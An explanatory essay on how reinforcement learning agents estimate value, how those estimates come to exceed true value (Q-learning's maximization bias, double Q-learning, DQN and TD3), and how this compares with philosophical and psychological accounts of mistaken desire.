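# Value estimates and reward in reinforcement learning as a model of mistaken desire

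## Reward, value and the estimate an agent acts on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, but nobody shows it the right action. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals. Researchers have used this approach to train programs that beat the best humans at backgammon, chess and Go, and neuroscientists have used the same mathematics to describe how animals learn.

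Most reinforcement learning agents choose by a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, rather than by reward itself, and the estimate can be wrong. If it is too high, the agent may pursue something that brings less reward than expected, somewhat as a person can want something badly and then find it was not worth having. Judging how far this comparison holds requires distinguishing three quantities that people often confuse in everyday speech: the reward the agent receives, the actual value of a situation, and the agent's estimate of that value.

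### The agent's task

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes the agent's task as a loop. At each time step the agent is in a *state*, which represents the information it has about its situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, which is always a single number, and the next state. In one example, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is whether its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

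The agent cannot change its rewards at will. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside the robot, because it defines the task. The theory does not restrict what a designer may reward. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*. In chess the reward is for winning, and for a squirrel it might have to do with nuts.

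What the agent should maximize is the total over time, which may call for passing up reward now. Sutton and Barto call the total from a given step onwards the *return*, and they usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts; as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Tasks that break into *episodes*, such as games or runs through a maze, do not need discounting for this, so γ can be 1.

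A small episodic task can show how an estimate goes wrong. A robot in a corridor chooses between two rooms, one with a charger and one with a lamp. Entering either room gives no reward. The episode ends one step later, with a reward of 10 in the charger room and 0 in the lamp room. The discount factor γ is 1.

### True value and the Bellman equation

How much return follows from a state depends partly on what the agent does next. Value is therefore always relative to a *policy*, the rule that selects the agent's actions. Formally, a policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The *true value* of a state is the return that would follow from it on average if the agent kept to its policy:

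vπ(s) = the average of G, starting from state s and following π

No reward can follow the end of an episode, so the end state has value 0. The charger room has true value 10, though the robot gets no reward for entering it. The lamp room has true value 0.

The true values of different states constrain one another. The return from now on is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state on, and taking averages on both sides gives the *Bellman equation*:

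vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ vπ(s′) ]

The bracket contains the reward r for one step plus the discounted value of the next state, s′. The term p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of that reward and next state when the agent takes action a in state s, and the inner sum runs over all such outcomes. The term π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the outer sum runs over the actions. The value of a state is therefore the average, weighted by these probabilities, of the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state.

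Sutton and Barto work this out for an agent that moves at random around a five-by-five grid, with γ at 0.9. The centre cell has value 0.7. Moves from it give no reward, and its four neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to 0.7. In another cell every move gives a reward of 10, but the cell's value is only 8.8 because the move takes the agent to a spot where it is likely to bump into the edge, with a reward of −1 each time. A cell where every move gives a reward of 5 has value 5.3, because the agent lands where it has a fair chance of reaching a rewarding cell again. The cell between these two has value 4.4, although no move from it gives a positive reward.

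Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a more recent textbook, also treats this property as central. Because the solution is unique, the reward function, environment and policy together determine the value of each state, so an estimate of that value can be wrong.

### Learning the estimate

An agent that knew all the probabilities could solve the equations outright. Usually it does not know them, so it keeps a *value estimate* V(s) for each state and corrects it from experience. One way is to wait until the episode ends, see what the return was, and move the estimate towards it, which the field calls a Monte Carlo method. *Temporal-difference learning* makes its correction after a single step:

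V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the agent's estimate for the state it has just left, R is the reward it received on leaving, and V(s′) is its estimate for the state it has reached. The sum R + γV(s′) is a new estimate for s, better informed because it includes a step the agent has now experienced. Subtracting the old estimate from the new one gives the *temporal-difference error*, which is positive when things look better than the agent had predicted and negative when they look worse. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this error that is added to V(s).

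Suppose the robot starts with every estimate at 0 and α at 0.5. On its first visit to the charger room it receives 10 and the episode ends, so the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 and the estimate for the room rises to 5. On the second run, the robot starts learning before it receives any reward. As it steps from the corridor into the room it receives 0, but the estimate for the room is now 5, so the error is 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 and the estimate for the corridor rises to 2.5. The robot then receives 10 in the room again, and the estimate for the room rises to 7.5. If the robot keeps choosing that door, both estimates climb towards 10.

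The value estimate for the corridor changed because of another estimate, with no reward in between. Sutton and Barto call this *bootstrapping*, or learning "a guess from a guess". Sutton (1988) found the idea in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of one position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next.

People do something similar when they drive home from work, to use the textbook's example. A driver leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes and ends up behind a slow truck. Ten minutes later she expects another 10. She can tell before she gets home that 15 was too low, because the 10 minutes gone and the 10 she still expects add up to 20, an error of 5. If she had waited until she arrived, she would have found an error of 8, since the drive from the highway took 23 minutes.

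Mathematicians have proved that, for a fixed policy, estimates updated from other estimates converge to the true values if each state has its own table entry, the agent keeps visiting the states, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. With a constant step size, the estimates come close to the true values and then keep fluctuating with the latest episodes, as they did in Sutton and Barto's five-state test.

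State values alone do not tell an agent what to do, as Murphy points out in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It also has to know which action leads where. Many algorithms therefore learn *action values*: the return to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. For the robot in the corridor these are 10 for the charger's door and 0 for the lamp's. (Other agents keep the policy and the value estimates in separate components.)

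### Reward is primary, but choices run on value

Sutton and Barto treat rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are only predictions of reward and the sole purpose of estimating them is to get more reward. Yet in their account the agent makes its choices based on values. In the corridor, both doors give a reward of 0 on entry, so a robot that went by immediate reward would have no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, it has to predict the reward that comes after the doorway. Values are also much harder to obtain than rewards, because the agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values from long experience and keep revising them.

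A state or an action can thus deserve a high value even if it brings no reward itself. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas gives the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding still has expected value because it is a necessary step towards drinking the coffee. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, draws the same contrast in more traditional philosophical terms, between the instrumental expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes.

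In his conversation with Patel, Sutton gives the example of capturing a piece in chess. The capture raises the player's prediction of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it, even though the capture is not itself a win. Barto made the same point to Communications of the ACM, in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, when he traced the temporal-difference algorithm to a theory of animal learning in which "predictors of reward act as reward themselves."

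That phrase describes learning accurately but would mislead as a definition. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates two roles that the standard theory gives to reward. Reward provides the signal that updates the estimates, and it is also the quantity the agent is supposed to maximize. A predictor of reward can stand in for reward as a teaching signal, as the charger room did for the corridor, but it adds nothing to the return.

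*Overvaluation* is the mistake of estimating a state's value above its true value. A high estimate for a state that gives no reward on arrival is no sign of this mistake, because a state's true value includes the rewards it leads to. A robot that enters the charger room with an estimate of 10 and receives 0 at the door has made no error, while any estimate above 0 for the lamp room would be an overvaluation. An observer who saw the robot receive 0 at both doors would have to watch for one more step to tell which estimate was too high.

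### The present policy and the best policy

True value depends on the policy, and an agent that is still learning seldom has the best one. Suppose the robot picks its door by tossing a coin. The corridor is then worth 5, the average of 10 and 0. Under the best policy, which always takes the charger's door, the corridor is worth 10. The rooms are worth 10 and 0 either way, because the robot has no further choices inside them.

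Sutton and Barto use a hole of golf to make the distinction, with a reward of −1 for every stroke. For a player who only ever putts, the tee has value −6. For one who always picks the best club the tee has value −3: two drives and a putt. Values under the best policy satisfy their own version of the Bellman equation, with the best action in place of the policy's average over actions:

v⋆(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v⋆(s′) ]

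An agent overvalues a state when its estimate exceeds the reward it can expect if it keeps following its present policy. An estimate of 10 for the corridor is therefore 5 too high for the coin-tossing robot, but it would be right for a robot that always went to the charger.

Ordinary algorithms can produce this kind of gap. In the textbook's cliff-walking test, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent explores by choosing a random move one time in ten. Sutton and Barto compared two temporal-difference methods on this grid, Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning updates each estimate using the value of the best action available in the next state, and it learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually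 takes next, and it learned a longer, safer path. Sarsa collected more reward during learning because the Q-learning agent kept falling off the cliff. Q-learning's estimates were right for an agent that never moves at random, but too high for the exploring agent in the test.

Sutton and Barto add that both methods would reach the best policy if the random moves were gradually phased out. The overvaluation would then disappear without the estimates falling, because the agent would come to follow the policy on which they are based.

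## Mistaken desire and its counterpart in a learning agent

The Bellman equation defines the value that an agent's estimate should match, but there is no such equation for what a person ought to want. Writers who call desires mistaken have had different errors in mind.

### How a desire can be mistaken

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and picks up a bottle of petrol, believing it is gin. Williams finds it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix what is in the bottle with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he has one. Yet if the man does drink it, his desire and belief explain the act in the same way as they would if the bottle held gin, and he is acting rationally given his false belief.

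Williams describes the man's desire in two ways. If it is a desire to drink what is in this bottle, it depends on a false belief. If it is a desire for gin, nothing is wrong with the desire, and his only mistake is thinking that this bottle will satisfy it.

Someone can also know exactly what they are going to get and be wrong about how much they will like it. The psychologists Gilbert and Wilson (2000) discuss such errors in *Miswanting*, where they define wanting as "a prediction of liking". For example, a diner orders a cheeseburger that looks and smells just as cheeseburgers always do, but has no interest in eating it when it arrives.

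In one experiment that Gilbert and Wilson describe, people chose in advance the snacks they would eat on three successive Mondays. They tended to mix their favourite with their next favourite, perhaps a Snickers bar for two weeks and tortilla chips for the third. When the day for the second-best snack came, they were disappointed. They knew what tortilla chips were, but they had overestimated their need for variety. In another experiment, students predicted how much they would enjoy a bite of spaghetti the next morning or evening. Distracted students based their predictions on how hungry they were at the time, while students who could think about it expected to enjoy spaghetti more in the evening. Neither the earlier hunger nor the time of day measurably affected how much they enjoyed it.

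People also misjudge how long a feeling will last. Assistant professors expected their tenure decision to affect their happiness for years, but former assistant professors who had missed tenure were no less happy than those who had got it. This study compared one group's forecasts with another group's reports, so it is weaker evidence than a study that followed the same people. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) also concludes that people often overestimate how much a future event will affect their happiness. For instance, when they are asked about life with incurable blindness, they imagine going blind rather than living with blindness.

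Gilbert and Wilson use "miswanting" broadly enough to include a diner who imagines a burger with half a pound of prime beef and gets three ounces of rubbery soy. His mistake is closer to that of the man with the petrol, because he was wrong about the object and might well have enjoyed the burger he imagined. The snack experiment is a purer case of misjudged liking.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates denies that people who pursue the wrong thing want it at all. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, admires despots because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they please. Socrates replies that despots do what they think best but not what they wish. People who take medicine wish for health, not for the medicine. Likewise, a despot who kills someone does so because he thinks he will be better off. If he ends up worse off, he has not done what he wished, even though he acted willingly on his own judgement,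 because that judgement was wrong. Socrates treats every such case much as Williams treats the desire for gin. The underlying desire, here for one's own good, is sound, but the person is mistaken about what will satisfy it.

### Matching the terms

The proposed comparison treats the value estimate as the counterpart of desire, because the agent uses it to choose. Reward corresponds to satisfaction, and a negative temporal-difference error to disappointment. Suppose the robot in the corridor starts with estimates of 6 for the lamp room and 0 for the charger room, and the step size α is 0.5.

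| In a person | In a learning agent | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Value estimate | 6 for the lamp room, 0 for the charger room |
| Acting on the stronger desire | Choosing the action with the higher estimate | The robot enters the lamp room |
| Satisfaction | Reward | 0 |
| Mistaken desire | Overvaluation | The estimate is 6 too high |
| Disappointment | Negative temporal-difference error | 0 + 0 − 6 = −6 |
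| Wanting the thing less afterwards | Moving the estimate by a fraction α of the error | The estimate falls from 6 to 3 |

Haas's guide *Reinforcement Learning* defends a theory of desire close to the first row. On this theory, to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. Because the theory includes expected value, it covers wanting to grind coffee beans as well as wanting to drink the coffee. The rival reward theory of desire covers only what people want for its own sake.

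The other rows need some qualification. Reward arrives at a single step, but people often want things whose benefits they expect to last, so the return is often a better counterpart of satisfaction. Suppose a professor correctly expects tenure to add 1 unit of happiness in the first month, and expects each later month to add 95% as much as the month before. The expected total is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. If the effect actually halves every month, the total is 2, and the professor has overestimated the return tenfold.

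Disappointment does not always show that a desire was mistaken. If a room gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 the rest, an estimate of 5 is correct, but every visit without a reward produces an error of −5. Similarly, a concertgoer can have had good reason to buy a ticket even if the band plays badly that night. Overvaluation shows up as a negative average error over many visits, so a single disappointment is little evidence of it.

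The reward is also harder to identify in an animal than in a robot. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, cites an argument by Juechems and Summerfield that no outside party awards an animal points the way a video game does. An animal has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and must derive the reward from them. Researchers still disagree about how.

Some behaviour that looks like mistaken desire may involve no value estimate. Chickens will keep pecking for hundreds of trials at a feeder that dispenses no seed. Haas's guide classifies this as an unlearned response, probably a product of evolution, so their continued pecking is not evidence that they overestimated the reward.

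### An agent whose desires another process edits

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a fuller picture of how desire and reward might interact. He considers model-based agents, which learn a model of what their actions lead to and use it to plan. He uses "desire" for anything in the agent's thinking that leads it to choose one action over another when both are possible and under consideration. This includes wanting to get out of debt and being unable to resist another cigarette.

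Byrnes starts with an agent that acts on its desires but has none yet. He adds a second process, which he calls a demon, that can edit the agent's desires. This process has access to the reward and to the agent's assessment of how far it is fulfilling its desires. When the two differ, the process changes the desires to reduce the difference. For example, if the agent has 10 points of desire for a situation that brings a reward of −5, the process lowers the desire. The edits are meant to make the strength of each desire match the total reward that its object brings.

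The editing process does not understand the world, what determines the reward, or what the desires are about, so it needs a crude rule for deciding which desire to change. Byrnes suggests that it might raise or lower the desire for whatever the agent is thinking about when the discrepancy appears. Suppose an agent tries a new dish while a song is playing, and the reward is higher than it predicted. If the agent is thinking about the song at that moment, the rule raises the desire for the song, although the reward came from the dish. The agent can thus acquire a mistaken desire even though the reward was correct and the process followed its rule.

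Gilbert and Wilson give an example of a related mistake. Someone hears that an uncle has recovered from an illness, then thinks about going to the circus and feels excited. They think the circus is exciting them, spend a lot on tickets and are bored when they get there. They misattribute the feeling while predicting what they will enjoy, whereas Byrnes's process misassigns credit after a reward has arrived.

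Byrnes also expects the edits to leave the agent with inconsistent desires. The same plan may seem attractive or unattractive depending on how the agent thinks about it. He sees no guarantee that further edits would remove the conflict, because the agent has not worked out how all the parts of its world model relate to one another.

In reinforcement learning, the editing process is the part of the learning algorithm that corrects predictions against actual reward. The desires correspond to two learned components: a *reward model*, which predicts the reward at a particular step, and a value function, which holds the value estimates. An agent that plans by imagining its next steps needs both, as the corridor example shows. When the robot imagines leaving the charger room, its value estimate drops from 10 to 0. With the value function alone, it could not tell whether its estimates were inconsistent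 or whether it expected to collect a reward on that step. If its reward model predicts 10 for that step, the estimates are consistent. An agent can make such checks in imagination, but Byrnes points out that it needs actual reward to connect its desires to anything in the world.

### The wrong bottle and the wrong taste

The man with the petrol and the people with the tortilla chips make errors that would sit in different parts of a model-based agent. Besides its reward model, such an agent has a *transition model*, which predicts the state that an action will lead to. It estimates the value of an action by combining the two:

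q̂(s, a) = Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) [ r̂(s′) + γ v̂(s′) ]

The hats mark learned quantities. The term p̂(s′ | s, a) is the predicted probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r̂(s′) is the predicted reward for reaching s′, and v̂(s′) is the estimated value of what follows. The sum runs over the possible next states.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to drink from a bottle, and the episode ends with the drink, so v̂ is 0. The agent predicts a reward of 10 for gin and −10 for petrol. Both predictions are right, but the bottle contains petrol and the transition model gives gin a probability of 1. So the agent estimates the value of drinking at 10, when the true value is −10.

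In the miswanting case, the bottle does contain gin and the transition model is right, but the agent loathes gin, so the reward for drinking it is −10. The reward model overestimates this reward by 20, so the estimated value of drinking is again 10 and the true value is again −10.

The agent should learn something different from the sip in each case. If it drank petrol, it can correct its prediction about this bottle and go on estimating a sealed bottle of gin at 10. If it drank gin and got a very low reward, it has to lower its reward prediction for gin, which lowers the estimate for every plan that ends in drinking gin. Similarly, Williams describes the man's desire both as a desire for what is in this bottle and as a desire for gin, and the man can lose the first and keep the second.

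A model-free agent stores an action's value and corrects it by trial and error, without a model of what the action leads to. Haas's guide associates this kind of learning with habit, as when an agent treats pressing a button as good because pressing it has brought reward before. In both cases above, a model-free agent would start with an estimate of 10 for drinking and receive a reward of −10. The error is −20, and with α at 0.5 the estimate falls to 0. The estimate is the same in both cases, before and after the sip, so the agent cannot tell from it whether the contents of the bottle or the taste of gin caused the error.

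This matters when the agent comes across a second bottle that looks the same and does contain gin. If the agent keeps one estimate for all such bottles, that estimate is now 0, which is 10 too low if the first bottle held petrol and 10 too high if the agent loathes gin. If it keeps a separate estimate for each bottle, and both started at 10, its estimate for the new one is still 10. That is right if the first bottle held petrol, but 20 too high if the agent loathes gin. Neither method gives the right estimate in both cases.

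A model-based agent can separate errors about transitions from errors about reward only if it can perceive the difference between gin and petrol. If its states record just "clear liquid from a gin bottle", the transition prediction will appear correct, and the agent will lower its reward prediction for gin after drinking petrol. Planning also has to stop somewhere. A chess player may look three moves ahead and then judge the resulting position by experience. An agent that does the same relies on a stored value v̂, which mixes the two kinds of error again. Byrnes notes that a "model-free" agent, meaning one trained without an explicit model, may still learn to plan ahead, depending on the details of its network.

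### Belief or desire

Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by saying that a person should change a belief that does not fit the world, but has a motive to change the world when it does not fit a desire. A value estimate resembles a belief in that it can be false and learning moves it towards the evidence. It also resembles a desire, because raising the estimate for one door can be enough to send the robot through it.

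Temporal-difference learning can produce predictions that we would not call desires. Haas takes an example from Sutton in which a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90% on Monday and at 60% on Tuesday. The method lowers the Monday prediction for similar weeks, but the forecaster need not want rain. A program that only watched the robot could likewise learn that the charger room has value 10 without ever moving. If a programmer reversed the robot's selection rule so that it chose the lowest estimate, the robot would head for the lamp room, and its estimates could be just as accurate for the new policy. These cases suggest that the estimate itself is a belief about return, and that it leads to action only when combined with a rule for selecting actions.

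Socrates could accept this description. The despot's estimate would be his judgement of what is best, and his wish would be for the return that he misjudged. But people's desires also need something to turn them into action, so the estimate's need for a selection rule does not prove that it is only a belief. According to one theory in Haas's guide, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The robot's disposition to enter the charger room depends on both the estimates and the selection rule, but only the estimates differ between the doors. Gilbert and Wilson define wanting as a kind of prediction, so on their view we need not choose between calling the estimate a belief and calling it a desire.

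Their definition suits desires for snacks and cheeseburgers, which people mostly want because they expect to enjoy them, but it suits other desires less well. Byrnes would not mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if processes in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A driver who finds that her estimate of the journey time was wrong has no comparable reason to resist correcting it. If a parent's love were only a prediction of reward, lowering it whenever the reward fell short would make it more accurate, and the parent would have no reason to object.

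## How a value estimate comes to exceed the reward that follows

A robot may overvalue the lamp room because its programmer set its initial estimate to 6. More often, overvaluation comes from learning, and it can arise even when every reward the agent receives is correct. Estimates are guaranteed to converge only if the policy is fixed, the values are stored in a table, the agent keeps visiting every state, and the rewards don't change. Most agents of practical interest fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

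### Crediting the lamp with the charger's reward

An Atari game can show far more screens than any agent will ever see, so the agent computes its estimate from *features* of the state, such as the brightness of an object, rather than storing a separate value for each screen. In the simplest case, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and adjusts the weights as it learns. Adjusting a weight changes the estimate for every state that shares the feature. This lets the agent estimate the value of states it has never visited, but it can also credit a reward to the wrong feature.

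Suppose the robot trains in rooms that always contain both a lamp and a charger, and that it receives a reward of 10 in each. Its estimate for a room is:

V(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is the lamp feature, which is 2 if the room has a lamp and 0 if it does not. The charger feature x₂ is 1 or 0, because the robot's sensor responds less strongly to chargers. *Gradient learning* changes each weight in proportion to the temporal-difference error and to the size of the feature:

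wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × xᵢ

Both weights start at 0, and the step size α is 0.1. On the first visit the error is 10, so the lamp weight rises by 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2 and the charger weight by 1. The estimate for the room is now 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. On the second visit the error is 5, the weights rise to 3 and 1.5, and the estimate reaches 7.5. The lamp weight is always twice the charger weight, so the two approach 4 and 2 as the estimate approaches 10.

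That estimate is right for every room the robot has visited. But if someone puts the lamp and the charger in separate rooms, the robot values the lamp at 2 × 4 = 8, when its true value is 0, and the charger at 1 × 2 = 2, when its true value is 10. The robot therefore goes to the lamp, and only further visits can correct its estimates.

In rooms with both objects, weights of 0 and 10 would have predicted the training rewards equally well, as would any other pair for which 2w₁ + w₂ = 10. Gradient learning starting from zero weights reaches the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 20 for weights of 4 and 2, compared with 100 for weights of 0 and 10. The lamp's advantage comes from the sensor's stronger response to lamps, not from the reward. If the sensor had responded twice as strongly to chargers as to lamps, the robot would have valued the charger at 8 and the lamp at 2, and gone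 to the right room.

Byrnes's agent credits a song with the reward from a new dish because it is thinking about the song when the reward arrives. The robot instead splits the credit between two things it always perceives together, and gives more to the one that stands out more.

This kind of error can make a value estimate too low as well as too high. The robot overvalues the lamp by 8 and undervalues the charger by 8, so its average error over the two rooms is 0. It goes to the lamp because it acts on the higher estimate, which here is the overestimate.

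### The highest of several noisy estimates

Choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates even when no feature misleads the agent. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the higher of the two is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is +1, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

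The effect grows with the number of actions. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. For a hundred actions it averages about 2.5. In general:

E[ maxₐ Q(a) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q(a) ]

Here Q(a) is the estimate for action a, and E is the average over the random errors. The right-hand side is the value of the agent's best action, but the value the agent computes from its estimates equals the left-hand side on average.

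Q-learning builds this error into its estimates because its update target, R + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a), contains the maximum. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment that isolates the cause by adding random noise with an average of 0 to the next-state estimates. Q-learning then settled on values above the optimal ones. The noise had little effect on Sarsa-style updates, which average over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum.

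Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the bias can be. If n actions have the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is on average too high by:

γε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The bias can make a state farther from the goal look better than a nearer one. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ is 0.95, and the five actions open to it one step before the goal are all worth 1. The true value two steps before the goal is then 0.95. But if ε is 0.1, the highest of the five estimates averages 1.067, and the agent learns a value of 0.95 × 1.067 = 1.013 for the farther state, which is more than the nearer state's true value of 1.

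On a longer path, discounting makes the true values of neighbouring steps differ less, so smaller errors can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions at each, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that ε has to stay below about 0.0094 under their worst-case assumptions. They expected less trouble in board games, where usually only a few moves are good and noise is less likely to give a bad move the highest estimate.

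Another experiment used a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. With one kind of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be higher than 1.

### Roulette and a second opinion

In the roulette test in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), an agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away for a reward of $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best action is to walk away. After updating the value of every action 100,000 times, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22.

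A lucky bet early on raises the highest estimate. Because the agent returns to the same table after each spin, that estimate enters the target for all the other bets, so the estimates rise together. Van Hasselt found that they ended within 4 cents of one another, so the high average was not due to a few lucky numbers.

The error faded slowly because the step size was 1/n for the nth update. With γ at 0.95, if all the bets share an overestimate, each new target still contains 95% of it, so the nth update removes only 0.05/n of the error. After 100,000 updates, 63% of the overestimate present after the first ten would remain. When van Hasselt used a step size that shrank more slowly, the estimates ended near $9.60, which was closer to a loss of 5 cents but still far from it.

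His remedy, *double Q-learning*, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When the agent updates table A, it uses A to pick the best-looking action in the next state but takes that action's value from B:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [ R + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) ]

Here a* is the action with the highest estimate in A. In the example with two worthless actions, A still overestimates a* whenever it overestimates either action. But B learned from different experience, so its estimate for a* is as likely to be 1 too low as 1 too high, and averages 0.

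Van Hasselt compares the bias in Q-learning to the winner's curse in economics. When several companies estimate what an oil field is worth, the one with the highest estimate wins the auction and tends to pay too much. Double Q-learning is like asking a second, independent surveyor about the field before setting the price.

Using a second table can make the estimate too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and errors in table A cause the worse one to be chosen a quarter of the time. Table B's value for the chosen action then averages 0.75, below the best action's value of 1. Van Hasselt proved that double Q-learning still converges to the true optimal values under much the same conditions as Q-learning. In roulette, it approached them far faster.

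Double Q-learning also helped in ways other than making estimates more accurate. In a small grid world, each step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random, and the agent could end the episode with a reward of 5 by reaching the goal and taking one more action. Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the start was not much closer to the true value of about 0.36. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate depends only on the order of the estimates, which can be right even when their sizes are wrong.

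With a separate table entry for each action, the bias does shrink as experience accumulates. *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound for a simple task in which rewards have a standard deviation of σ. After n episodes with k actions to choose from, Q-learning's expected overestimation is at least of the order of:

σ √(k log k) / √n

The agent needs four times as many episodes to halve this bound. The noise falls as the agent tries each action more often. With more actions, the same experience is spread over more estimates, and the agent takes the maximum over a larger set of noisy values.

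### Overestimation in deep reinforcement learning

The bias can arise without random rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table, on 49 deterministic Atari games. They compared the network's average value estimate during play with the discounted return that its best policy obtained. DQN overestimated in all 49 games.

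A simpler test in the same paper shows where the errors can come from. In every state, ten actions had the same true value. For each action, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a curve to exactly correct values at a sample of states, and each sample left out different states. The curves strayed from the true value between the sampled points, and in almost every state the highest of the ten was above it. More flexible curves passed through all the sampled points but strayed further between them. So an agent can generalize badly from perfect data and then turn these errors into overestimates by taking the maximum.

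"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" proves that the highest value estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent. Suppose all m actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of C, where C is greater than zero. Then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and a C of 1, the excess is at least a third.

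DQN already kept a second copy of its network, the *target network*, which stayed fixed for 10,000 steps at a time so that the targets didn't shift with every update. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy to value the action that the current network picked, and called the result Double DQN. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. In Asterix, where DQN's estimates had climbed steeply as its scores fell, the score rose from 70% to 180%.

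Reducing overestimation did not improve scores in every game. In Centipede the score fell from 63% to 21%, and DQN had already played Pong perfectly despite overestimating slightly. If all estimates are too high by the same amount, the agent makes the same choices as it would with correct ones. Someone who overestimates every restaurant in town equally will still pick the best one, though the meal will disappoint them. Overvaluation makes the agent pursue the wrong thing only if it affects some options more than others.

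Researchers sometimes give an agent high estimates on purpose, so that it tries actions it has rarely or never taken. But in roulette, Q-learning overvalued bets it had tried 100,000 times. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe such errors as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

Double DQN turned out to be an incomplete remedy. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested it on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated in all but one, Montezuma's Revenge. The target network is an older copy of the network it is meant to check, so it tends to overestimate the same actions.

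Nagarajan and colleagues trained two sets of estimates that shared most of one network but learned from different samples of experience. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised scores in 47. When they gave each set its own network, the estimates were often too low, and the gain over Double DQN fell from 31% to 23%. Separating the stored experience as well reduced the estimates further, but it left each network even less able to learn from the other's experience and substantially harmed scores.

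Agents that control robots often have a separate policy and a critic, the component that holds the value estimates. They seldom take an explicit maximum, but training pushes the policy towards whatever actions the critic rates highly, which favours overestimates in the same way. TD3, a widely used algorithm of this type, trains two critics and learns from the lower of their estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives its target as:

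y = R + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Recent papers disagree about whether TD3 overestimates or underestimates value. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maintains that TD3 and similar methods still overestimate, while *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that TD3 can underestimate. Both papers propose replacements, which is a reason to stress TD3's faults. Both may be right, since taking the lower of two critics' estimates subtracts an amount that depends on how much the critics disagree, and that amount may be smaller or larger than the bias. The second paper also found that overestimation helped in some environments and underestimation in others.

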